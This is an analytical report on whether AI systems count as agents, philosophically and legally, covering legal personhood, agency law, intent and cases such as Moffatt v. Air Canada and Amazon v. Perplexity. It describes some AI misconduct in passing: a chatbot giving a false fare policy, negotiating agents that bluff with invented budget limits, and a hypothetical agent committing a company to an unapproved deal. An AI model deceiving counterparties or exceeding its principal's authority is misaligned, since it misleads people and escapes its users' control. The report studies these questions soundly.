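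Benjamin Libet's experiments are the best-known evidence that people become conscious of intending to act only after the brain has begun preparing the action. Volunteers made a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and a brain signal that precedes such movements began about 350 milliseconds before the time at which they reported feeling the urge. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate their movements. Many philosophers reply that the conscious intention could still have helped cause the movement. The task also gave people no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas most everyday decisions respond to reasons. The finding therefore gives little support to the view that consciousness has no role in action, and it doesn't show that agency requires consciousness either.

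van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that governing oneself by rules of one's own making requires some form of consciousness. They leave both self-government and consciousness out of their own threshold for agency. On their account, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its abilities, its surroundings and what it has learned as an individual. A cat that has come to enjoy pushing mugs off tables fits this account well.

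Dung thinks that even reflection on reasons can be described without mentioning experience, as a system representing its reasons, assessing them and changing its behaviour as a result. His case for defining agency separately from consciousness is partly practical. Consciousness is so hard to detect that a definition of agency that depended on it would make agency hard to detect too. A critic can answer that being convenient doesn't make the definition true. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether anything could act intentionally without being conscious.

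### Infants and animals

Wong describes an older view that action requires reason and reason requires language. He thinks philosophers reached it by applying conditions that fit healthy adults to every agent. He distinguishes whether a particular movement was something a creature did from whether the creature can act at all. Philosophers could ignore the second question while they discussed adults, but not when they turn to infants, animals or machines.

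The distinction exposes a gap in the argument from adults. A woman has a reason when she kicks a ball, but not when her leg kicks because a doctor taps her knee. Having a reason may be what distinguishes her actions from her reflexes, but something else might distinguish them in babies, so a baby's kick isn't necessarily a reflex even if the baby can't have reasons. Wong points to Tyler Burge's work on primitive agency, which suggests that some actions don't require reason or even a mind.

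Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that requiring agents to have beliefs and desires excludes most animals as well as machines. How many it excludes depends on what counts as a belief. Adams and Dickinson's rats changed their behaviour when the value of its outcome changed, so they would have beliefs under some of the weaker definitions, but not under Davidson's, which requires language.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats these criteria as conditions on all agency, but it is weaker against someone who offers them as an account of one kind. Defenders of the standard theory can say it explains intentional agency and accept that simpler kinds exist. Frankfurt's account already allows for agents that are not persons, and Korsgaard also thinks that animals act, though not on reasons they have reflected on.

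Adults can also have trouble meeting the more demanding criteria. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. They concluded that people often interpret themselves much as an observer would, although their explanations may still be correct. This is a problem for Korsgaard's criterion if people sometimes construct their endorsement after they act. She could reply that agency requires the ability to reflect and to change course as a result, not to explain every action correctly.

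### What a language-model agent would need

For the expense-filing agent, each criterion sets a different requirement.

| Criterion | What the agent would need | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's reasons | Something like a belief and a desire that together give it a reason to submit a claim, and that cause the submission in the right way | A submission that happens to match the instruction |
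| Goal-directed control | A representation of what each step leads to and how valuable that is, which guides its choice | Repeating a step because it earned rewards in training |
| Bratman's intentions | A plan that later steps rely on, that rules out conflicting steps, and that it reconsiders only for good reason | A plan in its notes that later steps ignore |
| Frankfurt's second-order desires | An attitude towards its own motives that affects which of them moves it | A sentence saying that it wants to be helpful |
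| Korsgaard's endorsement | The ability to judge whether something is a reason, and to act differently if it decides that it is not | An explanation written after the event |

Deviant causal chains can occur in software too. Suppose the agent plans to cancel a duplicate claim, but writes out its plan at such length that the program crashes, and the crash deletes the claim. The plan caused the result it describes, but not in the right way. To apply Peacocke and Bishop's idea, an engineer could check whether small changes in the plan, such as choosing a different claim to cancel, would have led to matching changes in the result.

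An engineer could also adapt the rat experiment. Suppose the agent is working through a long list of hotel and restaurant bills, with instructions to recover as much money as possible. It reads that the company no longer refunds hotels, but nobody tells it to stop filing hotel claims. The expense system accepts every claim without showing whether it will be paid, just as the lever produced no food during the test. In a control run, the agent reads instead that the company no longer refunds restaurants. If the agent's behaviour is goal-directed, it should drop the hotel claims in the first run and keep filing them in the second. Even this result would not show whether the agent endorsed its reasons.

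Under Bratman's criterion, if an agent keeps its plan in a file outside the language model, the commitment may belong to the whole system of model, program and notes. A person who relies on a diary also keeps some of her plans outside her head, but a diary entry expresses her intention only if it shapes what she goes on to do. The same would apply to the agent's file.

Frankfurt's and Korsgaard's criteria raise the question of where an agent's values come from. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people raised under strong oppression, because training imposes values on the systems from outside. But all children get their first values from other people, so an outside origin can't be what disqualifies the systems. A more defensible requirement is that the agent can examine and revise the values it has received, and that these revisions change what it does as well as what it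 writes about itself.

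## Legal persons, representatives and contracting software

A judge deciding a dispute about a company needs to know whether the company can hold rights and duties, and whether the person who signed a contract for it was entitled to do so. She doesn't need to know whether the company has intentions or anything at stake. Her answers depend on legal status and relationships, so they can differ from a philosopher's answers about agency. For example, a dog that steals a sausage acts in the ordinary sense, but the butcher can't sue it, while creditors can sue even a shell company.

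### Persons and things

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. A legal person is a subject. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter.

When an object causes harm, lawyers usually look for a person or company to hold liable. A manufacturer may be liable if a car's brakes fail, and a dog's owner may be liable if it bites someone, even if she was not at fault. Some cases do name a thing as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), without holding it responsible for anything. Alexander and colleagues explain that suing a thing allows a court to decide who is entitled to it even when the owner is absent or unknown.

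Human beings are natural persons, while companies are persons only because the law creates them. A legislature can create or abolish a company, but it can only recognise or fail to recognise a child as a person. Some countries have also created legal persons to protect rivers. Alexander and colleagues argue that the person in these cases is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, because a parliament cannot create or abolish the river itself.

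A legal person can lack legal agency, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) defines as the ability of legal persons to create, change or end rights and duties through what they do. For example, a newborn who inherits a house is a legal person and owns the house, but lacks the legal agency to sell it.

### One status or a bundle of rights and duties

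In a 2015 case about chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" way for establishing rights. On this view, legal personhood is a single status that an entity either has or lacks.

Comparing a child with a company tests this view. A ten-year-old can own a house and sue through an adult, but she can usually get out of a contract she makes herself. A company can make binding contracts through its officers, but investors can buy and sell it or dissolve it when they no longer need it, and nobody may treat a child in either way.

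A defender of the single status can say that the child and the company are persons in the same sense but hold different rights and duties. Personhood would then be only the capacity to hold at least one right or duty. Enslaved people in the United States would have been legal persons by that test, because courts before the Civil War punished them for crimes and so treated them as having duties. Yet those courts also treated them as property, and the law denied them nearly everything that the status normally brings.

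Cases like this support the legal philosopher Visa Kurki's bundle theory, which holds that personhood consists of many separable elements, such as owning property, suing, making contracts, answering for crimes and being protected from ownership. An entity is a legal person if it has enough of them. Some elements are passive, so a newborn can have them, while others require the ability to act. Forrest, in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), similarly points out that legal personhood has long come in degrees, since some people have had more rights than others.

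Kurki applies the theory to AI in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his 2019 book. He argues that an AI system that does not matter for its own sake could be a legal person only because it can bear duties or carry out legal transactions. He thinks we could treat future systems that can act like a human being in the relevant respects as persons if they performed like individual humans in enough legal contexts, such as owning and contracting. For most of his purposes, it doesn't matter whether they "really" think. This is close to a functional criterion, though it concerns what a system can do within the law.

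The bundle theory describes the child and the company better, but it leaves open how many elements are enough for personhood. Courts can often avoid that question, since a judge can decide whether a child's sale of her bicycle is binding without settling what personhood is in general. Treating personhood as a single status is more useful when the dispute is about whether a court should hear a claim at all, as it was for the chimpanzees. Under the bundle theory, the law could grant an AI one element, such as owning a fund that pays compensation, without the others.

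### Acting for someone else

An estate agent who leases a flat on its owner's behalf must be a legal person and must also have a particular relationship with the owner. The standard US account of that relationship is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes judge-made law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. It uses "agent" for what this report calls a legal representative. Section 1.01 defines the relationship in three parts.

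- The principal shows that she agrees to have another person act on her behalf.
- That person agrees to do so.
- The principal has control over how that person acts for her.

A neighbour who leases out a flat without asking the owner is not the owner's representative, however good the terms are. Representation also requires a right of control. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a company had given $8,000 in sponsorship to a website whose operator posted an allegedly false claim that a woman owned looted paintings. All the judges agreed that the company was not liable for what the operator did, because it had no right to control what he published. It didn't matter that the company presumably hoped to benefit.

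A representative also has a duty to be loyal to the principal, follow her lawful instructions and stay within his authority. An estate agent who secretly takes money from a tenant to accept a low rent breaks his duty to the owner.

The Restatement requires less of representatives than of principals. A principal must be legally able to do the act herself, so if a ten-year-old could escape a contract she signed, she can also escape it when an adult signs for her. But a child can represent an adult if she has a minimum of physical and mental ability. If a mother sends her daughter to order a week's groceries on account, the mother has to pay. This might suggest that a program competent enough to order groceries could be a representative too.

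### What the other side may believe

Representatives can bind their principals through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has communicated to him. Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes about the representative's authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal did, not just to the representative's own claims.

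DeMott describes a case in which a man emailed a railway company offering to buy disused railcars for scrap. He dismantled them and took them away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express, a firm that shared an office with him and had given him an email address at its domain. In 2006 the court decided that the address showed only that he had some connection with the firm. Otherwise, it reasoned, a night watchman with a company email address could make the same contracts as the president.

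Thomas Edison's record company lost a case over a promise its representative had no authority to make. The company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The representative was allowed to promise only payment that depended on each recital's takings, but he promised unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. The singers had no reason to suspect this limit on his authority, so his promise bound the company.

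Both cases matter to a business that puts an AI agent on its website. According to a guide to liability for AI agents on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, customers are likely to argue that the agent's statements are the business's own. The business chose to put the agent there, much as Edison's company chose its representative. A private instruction never to offer more than a ten per cent discount may not help the business if customers could not have known about it.

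### Why a program is not a representative

Under the Restatement, both the principal and the representative must be persons, which means individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Under its commentary, a computer program cannot be either party. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the commentary classifies programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. Animals are also instrumentalities, so they cannot be principals or representatives either, even though, according to the accompanying notes, they have purposes and desires.

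DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. On this view, users can bear more responsibility than they would if the program were a representative. An employer may escape liability for harm that an employee causes while pursuing his own business. The user of a malfunctioning program can't use this defence because, on DeMott's account, a program has no business of its own.

The lawyer Joseph Sommer, whom the Restatement cites, gives four reasons for excluding programs: they owe no duties, no one can sue them, they have no interests, and they lack volition because they only follow their programming. The first two add little to the claim that programs are not legal persons, since a legislature could change both by making them persons. The other two are about the programs themselves. Enactivists would agree that current AI systems have no interests, but Powell disputes the claim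 about volition. He argues that Sommer and the Restatement were considering programs that follow fixed steps, whereas autonomous systems can handle unanticipated events. He also notes that the commentary describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which allows for their status to change.

Powell is probably right that the older description no longer fits, because the expense-filing agent, unlike a typewriter, can change its plan after reading a policy. But legal agency requires more than the ability to adapt. A human representative who agrees to act for someone accepts duties that a court can enforce, for example by making him hand over a secret commission. The expense-filing agent can produce the sentence "I agree to act for you", but it has no money of its own that a court could make it hand over.

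Agency law can still help us think about AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify problems AI agents share with human representatives. The user knows less than the agent about what it is doing, has to leave it some discretion, and needs it to be loyal. But Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make decisions very quickly, at large scale and in ways people can't interpret.

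### Contracts between machines

Software can form contracts without being a legal representative. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without an individual's review. Under Section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms. If a bakery's stock program orders flour overnight from a mill's sales program, the bakery and the mill have a contract.

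The programs are not parties to this contract. As DeMott points out, the Act's definition of a "person" does not cover electronic agents, and the official commentary describes them as tools of the people who use them. The bakery owes the price and the mill owes the flour. "Agent" therefore means something different in the Act than in the Restatement.

This works well for a program that reorders flour when stocks run low, but less well for an agent with a broader instruction. Suppose a company tells a language-model agent to reduce its transport costs, and the agent commits the company to a five-year deal that no manager would have approved. If a human buyer had made the deal, a court would ask whether the buyer had actual or apparent authority. A law-firm article about AI-run payments, also on Mondaq, predicts that courts will usually treat such a deal as if the user had made it. But they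 may still have to decide how much an instruction as vague as "reduce costs" allowed.

Mondaq's guide considers the same problem for consumers who use agents to shop. The answer is likely to depend on how much authority the consumer gave the agent, what she led the shop to believe by using it, and whether the agent asked for confirmation before buying. It is also unclear whether she has agreed to a shop's terms if only her agent accessed them.

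### Three disputes about responsibility for software

Courts and tribunals have begun to decide cases in which liability depends on how they classify software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that idea and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

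The tribunal didn't need to decide whether software could ever be a representative. Even if it could, that would probably not have helped Air Canada, because principals are often responsible for what their representatives tell customers. The decision does not bind other courts.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California considered whether a software company could be an agent of its customers. Workday supplies employers with software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it for discrimination, saying that more than a hundred of his applications to employers using the software had failed. US anti-discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and in 2024 the judge let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it.

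Mobley sued Workday, which is a company and therefore a legal person. The software's actions mattered as evidence of the work that Workday had taken on. Mondaq's guide reports the court as reasoning that Workday's tools could function as the employer's agent, which could give the mistaken impression that the court recognised software as a legal agent. The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so it did not establish that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

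*Amazon v. Perplexity* was a dispute about who had entered a website. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute that punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

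A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if users had. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They concluded that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI agent.

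"Whoever" includes companies, and Perplexity was also involved in each visit, so the assistant's being a tool does not explain why the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the product's design was decisive, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon at all times and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. An assistant with the same abilities that ran entirely on Perplexity's servers might therefore lead to a different result, even though it would be no more or less of an agent in any philosophical sense.

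The judges said their ruling did not create a general legal regime for AI agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as claims for civil wrongs, and they left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that courts may now look more closely at how much a provider helps its users. A provider that helps too much could be legally treated as the one acting, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

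FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. Amazon argues that the ruling has weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents entering their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

### Should the law make AI systems persons?

Idaho passed a statute in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. According to Mondaq's article on AI-run payments, no federal or state law in the US recognises an AI system as an independent legal actor. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused, but the European Union has not adopted the proposal.

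The usual argument for giving AI systems limited legal personhood is that it would ensure compensation for the people they harm. An AI system could hold assets and carry insurance, and a victim could claim against it without proving which programmer or user was at fault. But legislators could get the same result without creating a new kind of legal person by making the company that runs the system liable regardless of fault and requiring it to carry insurance. Personhood might even make victims worse off, because a developer could assign its riskiest work to an AI system with hardly any money and leave victims with only that system to sue.

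California already bars a simpler way of shifting blame to AI. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A legislature could keep this rule if it made AI systems legal persons, so the risk of shifting blame is a reason to draft the law carefully rather than a decisive objection to personhood.

Alexander and colleagues are more concerned about whether the law will remain coherent. Today's disputes about copyright and liability may be manageable if AI systems remain objects. But if people wanted to marry their robot companions or leave them money, courts might give conflicting answers as they tried to fit such cases into rules designed for things. Alexander and colleagues therefore think the law may have to treat some advanced future systems as subjects. Their argument is about systems that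 may exist one day, so it gives little reason to change the status of the expense-filing agent now.

Powell goes further and argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons in agency law, because he thinks personhood depends on the moral recognition of autonomy. But companies are legal persons whether or not they have moral autonomy, and children are persons before they have much of it. Autonomy might still be a good reason to grant personhood to an AI system, but the law doesn't generally require it.

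Powell discusses, as a second-best option, a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern. Someone would set up a limited liability company, put an autonomous system in control of it, and leave the company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the system would act through it. Whether this is possible depends on each US state's law, and legislatures could amend their company statutes to stop it.

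Opponents worry that personhood would give AI systems rights as well as liabilities. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) argues that treating AI systems as tools is more defensible than treating them like animals, and that courts should keep applying ordinary product liability law to them. On Kurki's theory, however, a legislature could let a system own a compensation fund without giving it a right to free speech or protection from being switched off. Opponents can reply that legal categories tend to expand, as they have for companies, and that the expansion may be hard to stop once a legislature grants the first right.

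Fourie thinks the debate has focused too much on whether AI systems are moral agents. He considers it unlikely that any AI technology meets the high threshold for moral agency, but he points out that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it doesn't meet that threshold. He therefore suggests considering legal agency for sufficiently capable systems whose persistent behaviour we cannot adequately attribute to a particular human decision. This would add a layer of accountability, and developers, owners and users would remain responsible.

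The separation is helpful because it shows that denying moral agency to AI doesn't settle its legal status. It gives less reason to think the extra layer is needed. A company can be liable for harm that no particular employee decided to cause, so there can still be a defendant when a human decision is hard to find. Fourie also acknowledges that it would be harder to work out how such a system could bear duties and what should happen if it broke them. Fining a system that owns nothing would have no effect, and if its developer has to supply the money, it may be simpler to fine the developer.

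A legislature would also have to decide what counts as the legal person. For the expense-filing agent, it could be the whole system or just the language model, which may also be running in thousands of other agents. A public register could give each agent a name and an address for lawsuits, as company registers do for companies. The legislature would still need a rule for what happens to an agent's debts when its owner replaces the model or deletes the notes.

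## How the law finds intent and assigns conduct

After a court identifies the legal persons in a case, it must decide what each of them did and often what each intended. Intent matters most in criminal law, where a conviction normally requires both a voluntary act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*).

### The act and the state of mind

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, doesn't count reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary acts. It also doesn't count movements that someone else forces on a person, like the lifted arm in the voting example. But it counts habitual movements as voluntary, so a crime doesn't require the goal-directed control that psychologists look for in rats.

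The Code then ranks four guilty states of mind. Suppose a roofer throws a broken slate to the ground and it kills a passer-by.

| State of mind | What the Code requires | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | He wants the woman below dead and aims at her |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants to get rid of the slate, but knows that it will almost certainly kill someone in the crowd |
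| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He knows that people often walk there and throws it without looking |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | It never occurs to him that anyone might be below |

Recklessness and negligence also require that his behaviour fall far short of what one could expect of a reasonable person. Even if the slate travels the same path in all four cases, the Code treats a purposeful or knowing killing as murder, a reckless one usually as manslaughter and a negligent one as negligent homicide.

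In everyday speech, people intend only what they aim to bring about. The law of civil wrongs uses "intent" more broadly. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could have intended her fall, even without wanting it, if he knew with substantial certainty that she was about to sit where the chair had been.

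### Finding intent without seeing a mind

Courts usually infer a state of mind from what someone did and the circumstances. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) go further, arguing that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a report of someone's mental state. Their best support comes from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court applied an objective standard and enforced the agreement, whatever he privately intended, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

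Criminal cases support them less well. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which a man took used bomb casings from a government range and said he had thought they were abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he really believed this. The jury would have had to infer his belief from his conduct and the circumstances, but his guilt depended on the belief itself. Zehmer's conduct, by contrast, settled the matter whatever he was thinking.

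Courts attribute employees' acts and mental states to their company, because a company has no mind of its own. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had arranged. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Under this approach, if one clerk knows that the law requires a report on large cash withdrawals and another knows that a customer has made one, the bank counts as knowing both facts, even if neither clerk does.

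This method works only if people know or intend something. It can combine what two clerks know, but if a program made the decision and no employee knew about it, there is no knowledge to combine.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a version of this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. Quoine failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

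A party can sometimes escape a contract if it made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial court found that the traders dealing with B2C2 honestly believed the platform had safeguards against such prices. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted as B2C2's.

According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial court had considered only what he knew when he wrote the software, but the Court of Appeal also considered what he knew up to the moment the contract was formed. He did not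 have the required knowledge, so the trades stood.

The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. He doubted that "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" should bind anyone if every reasonable trader would see a gross error.

B2C2's program was deterministic (it always did the same thing in the same circumstances), so its programmer's expectations were a fair guide to its behaviour. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, leaves open whether the majority's approach extends to AI agents. If a company tells a language-model agent to get a good price, the agent may choose a figure no programmer considered. The company could then deny knowing about any mistake by arguing that the agent behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting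 judge's approach would avoid this, but traders would be less certain that their contracts were binding, since the result would depend on what a court later thought reasonable.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also address the danger that people could use software to escape liability that depends on intent. They want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of someone who manages another person's money, they argue that a firm using a program for the job should have the same duty.

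Their justification is that inquiries into a person's actual state of mind protect human liberty. A US public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this rule, people might keep quiet about public affairs for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. A program has no political liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

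If a man asks a chat model to list another person's crimes and it invents several, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a possibly defective product, not as a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and respond to new problems. The man has intentions, so the ordinary rules would apply to him if he published the list, with adjustments for the known risk that models invent things. In copyright law, Ayres and Balkin would let an AI company rely on a fair-use defence if it had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement.

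Ayres and Balkin's proposal depends more on the argument about liberty than on the claim that AI lacks intentions. List, who credits many AI systems with beliefs and desires, could reject that claim and still accept the proposal, because a system can have goals without having a citizen's interest in free speech. A harder problem for the proposal is that companies and users are people, or groups of people, with liberties of their own. Ordinary negligence is a reasonable basis for making them pay compensation, but a less reasonable one for punishing them. Even the lowest level of fault in the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Both of Ayres and Balkin's worked examples are civil, and the proposal is more convincing in civil law than in criminal law.

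### The phantom agent's five factors

Gervais and Nay call an AI system a "phantom agent" because it affects people's legal rights without being a legal person. They distinguish between an entity's legal status, the attribution of conduct and intent, and governance (liability rules, regulation and insurance). A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a company without giving the system any rights. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do so.

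- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's behaviour went beyond what a human told it to do.
- Goal persistence: whether it adapted to obstacles and kept working towards an objective.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its designers built it to win trust or emotional attachment.
- Opacity: whether anyone, including its designers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- Deployment context: whether it operates in a high-risk field or among vulnerable people.

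The factors have no fixed weights, and the same system's conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one. No recognised legal test yet includes these factors, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq.

Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software, denied permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. It rarely just repeated a failed command. It sometimes changed programming language and sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. It completed the task more often with all four obstacles than with mild difficulties, apparently because small repairs were then useless and it had to start again with a different approach.

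In the second experiment, two agents with opposing instructions negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, typically in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. The agents proposed terms that nobody had given them and bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits.

The agents did more than a fixed script could, since a script that retries one command keeps the same method as well as the same goal. The results are weaker evidence of intent, because Gervais and Nay did not vary the value of the outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats, or compare the agents with simpler programs. The negotiations produced false statements, but a court considering fraud would usually also ask whether anyone knew they were false. Anthropic's Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay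 present this as a further sign of autonomy, but it is also a reason to want the experiments repeated independently.

*AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, from Nay's company Norm Ai, reports that the average "intentionality score" experts gave Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The experts considered autonomy, persistence and similar signals, but the company doesn't explain how they turned these into scores, so the increase is hard to interpret.

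The other three factors have little to do with whether a system intends anything. If a company moves a chatbot from a warehouse to a children's toy, the deployment context factor makes its conduct easier to treat as intentional, though nothing inside the chatbot has changed. Opacity is an even odder test, because our inability to explain a machine's behaviour is no evidence that the machine meant it. Opacity may be a good reason to require more proof from the company that controls the evidence, and Gervais and Nay partly use it that way, but a court could do this without calling the machine's conduct intentional.

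### Scoring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, focus more on the system itself. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores it from 0 to 4 on each of five properties, using only its observable behaviour.

| Property | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps a goal within one context | Keeps robust goals across contexts |
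| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Identifies the direct results of its actions | Reliably compares many possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Starts simple subtasks itself | Directs itself across contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks at once | Reliably finishes medium-length tasks | Persists despite deliberate interference |
| Coherence | Reasons incoherently | Is mostly consistent, with breakdowns | Reasons consistently across contexts |

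Evaluators would use planning problems, tasks that require tools, and interruptions or distractions to produce the relevant behaviour. The overall score is the average:

$$\text{FIT}=\frac{P+F+V+T+C}{5}$$

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Systems at higher levels need closer oversight, such as human approval of important actions or limits on which tools they can use.

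Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested a real system. Their one example is an imagined assistant that drafts contracts and revises them without being asked, which they score at about 3.0, or level 3. They call the thresholds provisional and acknowledge that evaluators may disagree on scores and that systems might behave differently when evaluated.

Suppose evaluators gave the expense-filing agent 3 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 2 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. Its average would be 2.6, or level 2. If its developer improved its foresight to 4, the average would rise to 3.0 and the agent would move up to level 3, even though it might now be better at avoiding harm. A developer could also lower the score by limiting how far ahead the agent plans, which Chiappetta and Mahari list as one way to reduce intentionality. They partly address this problem by recommending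 that developers also look at the separate scores, and restrict long or self-started tasks when a persistent system has poor foresight.

The test is also of limited use in deciding a particular case. Culpability under the Model Penal Code depends on a person's state of mind towards a particular act or result. The roofer has the same general abilities whether he aims at the woman or never thinks of her, so he would score the same either way. Likewise, a high score would show that an agent can pursue goals, but not that it intended to cancel the wrong claim.

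### A fact about the system or a rule about people?

The three proposals differ in how far they assess the system or the people around it. Chiappetta and Mahari's score depends only on how the system behaves, though it doesn't measure the intention behind any one act. Ayres and Balkin's rule mainly concerns the care people took with a risky technology. It would work in much the same way if the technology had no goals, and they say that human beings are the real parties in interest. Gervais and Nay's factors cover both the system and the people, so the label "intentional" could mean that a system pursued a goal persistently, or only that it was talking to children.

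Even when the law considers only people's mental states, facts about the system matter because people can know them. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that releases an agent in a high-risk field, knowing that it works around obstacles, may be consciously disregarding a risk, which is recklessness. They add that refusing to test the agent could amount to wilful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge when someone is aware that a fact is highly probable and avoids confirming it. On this view, the agent's persistence is evidence of what its developer knew, and a court doesn't have to decide whether the agent itself had a guilty mind.

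### Intrusions that no person chose

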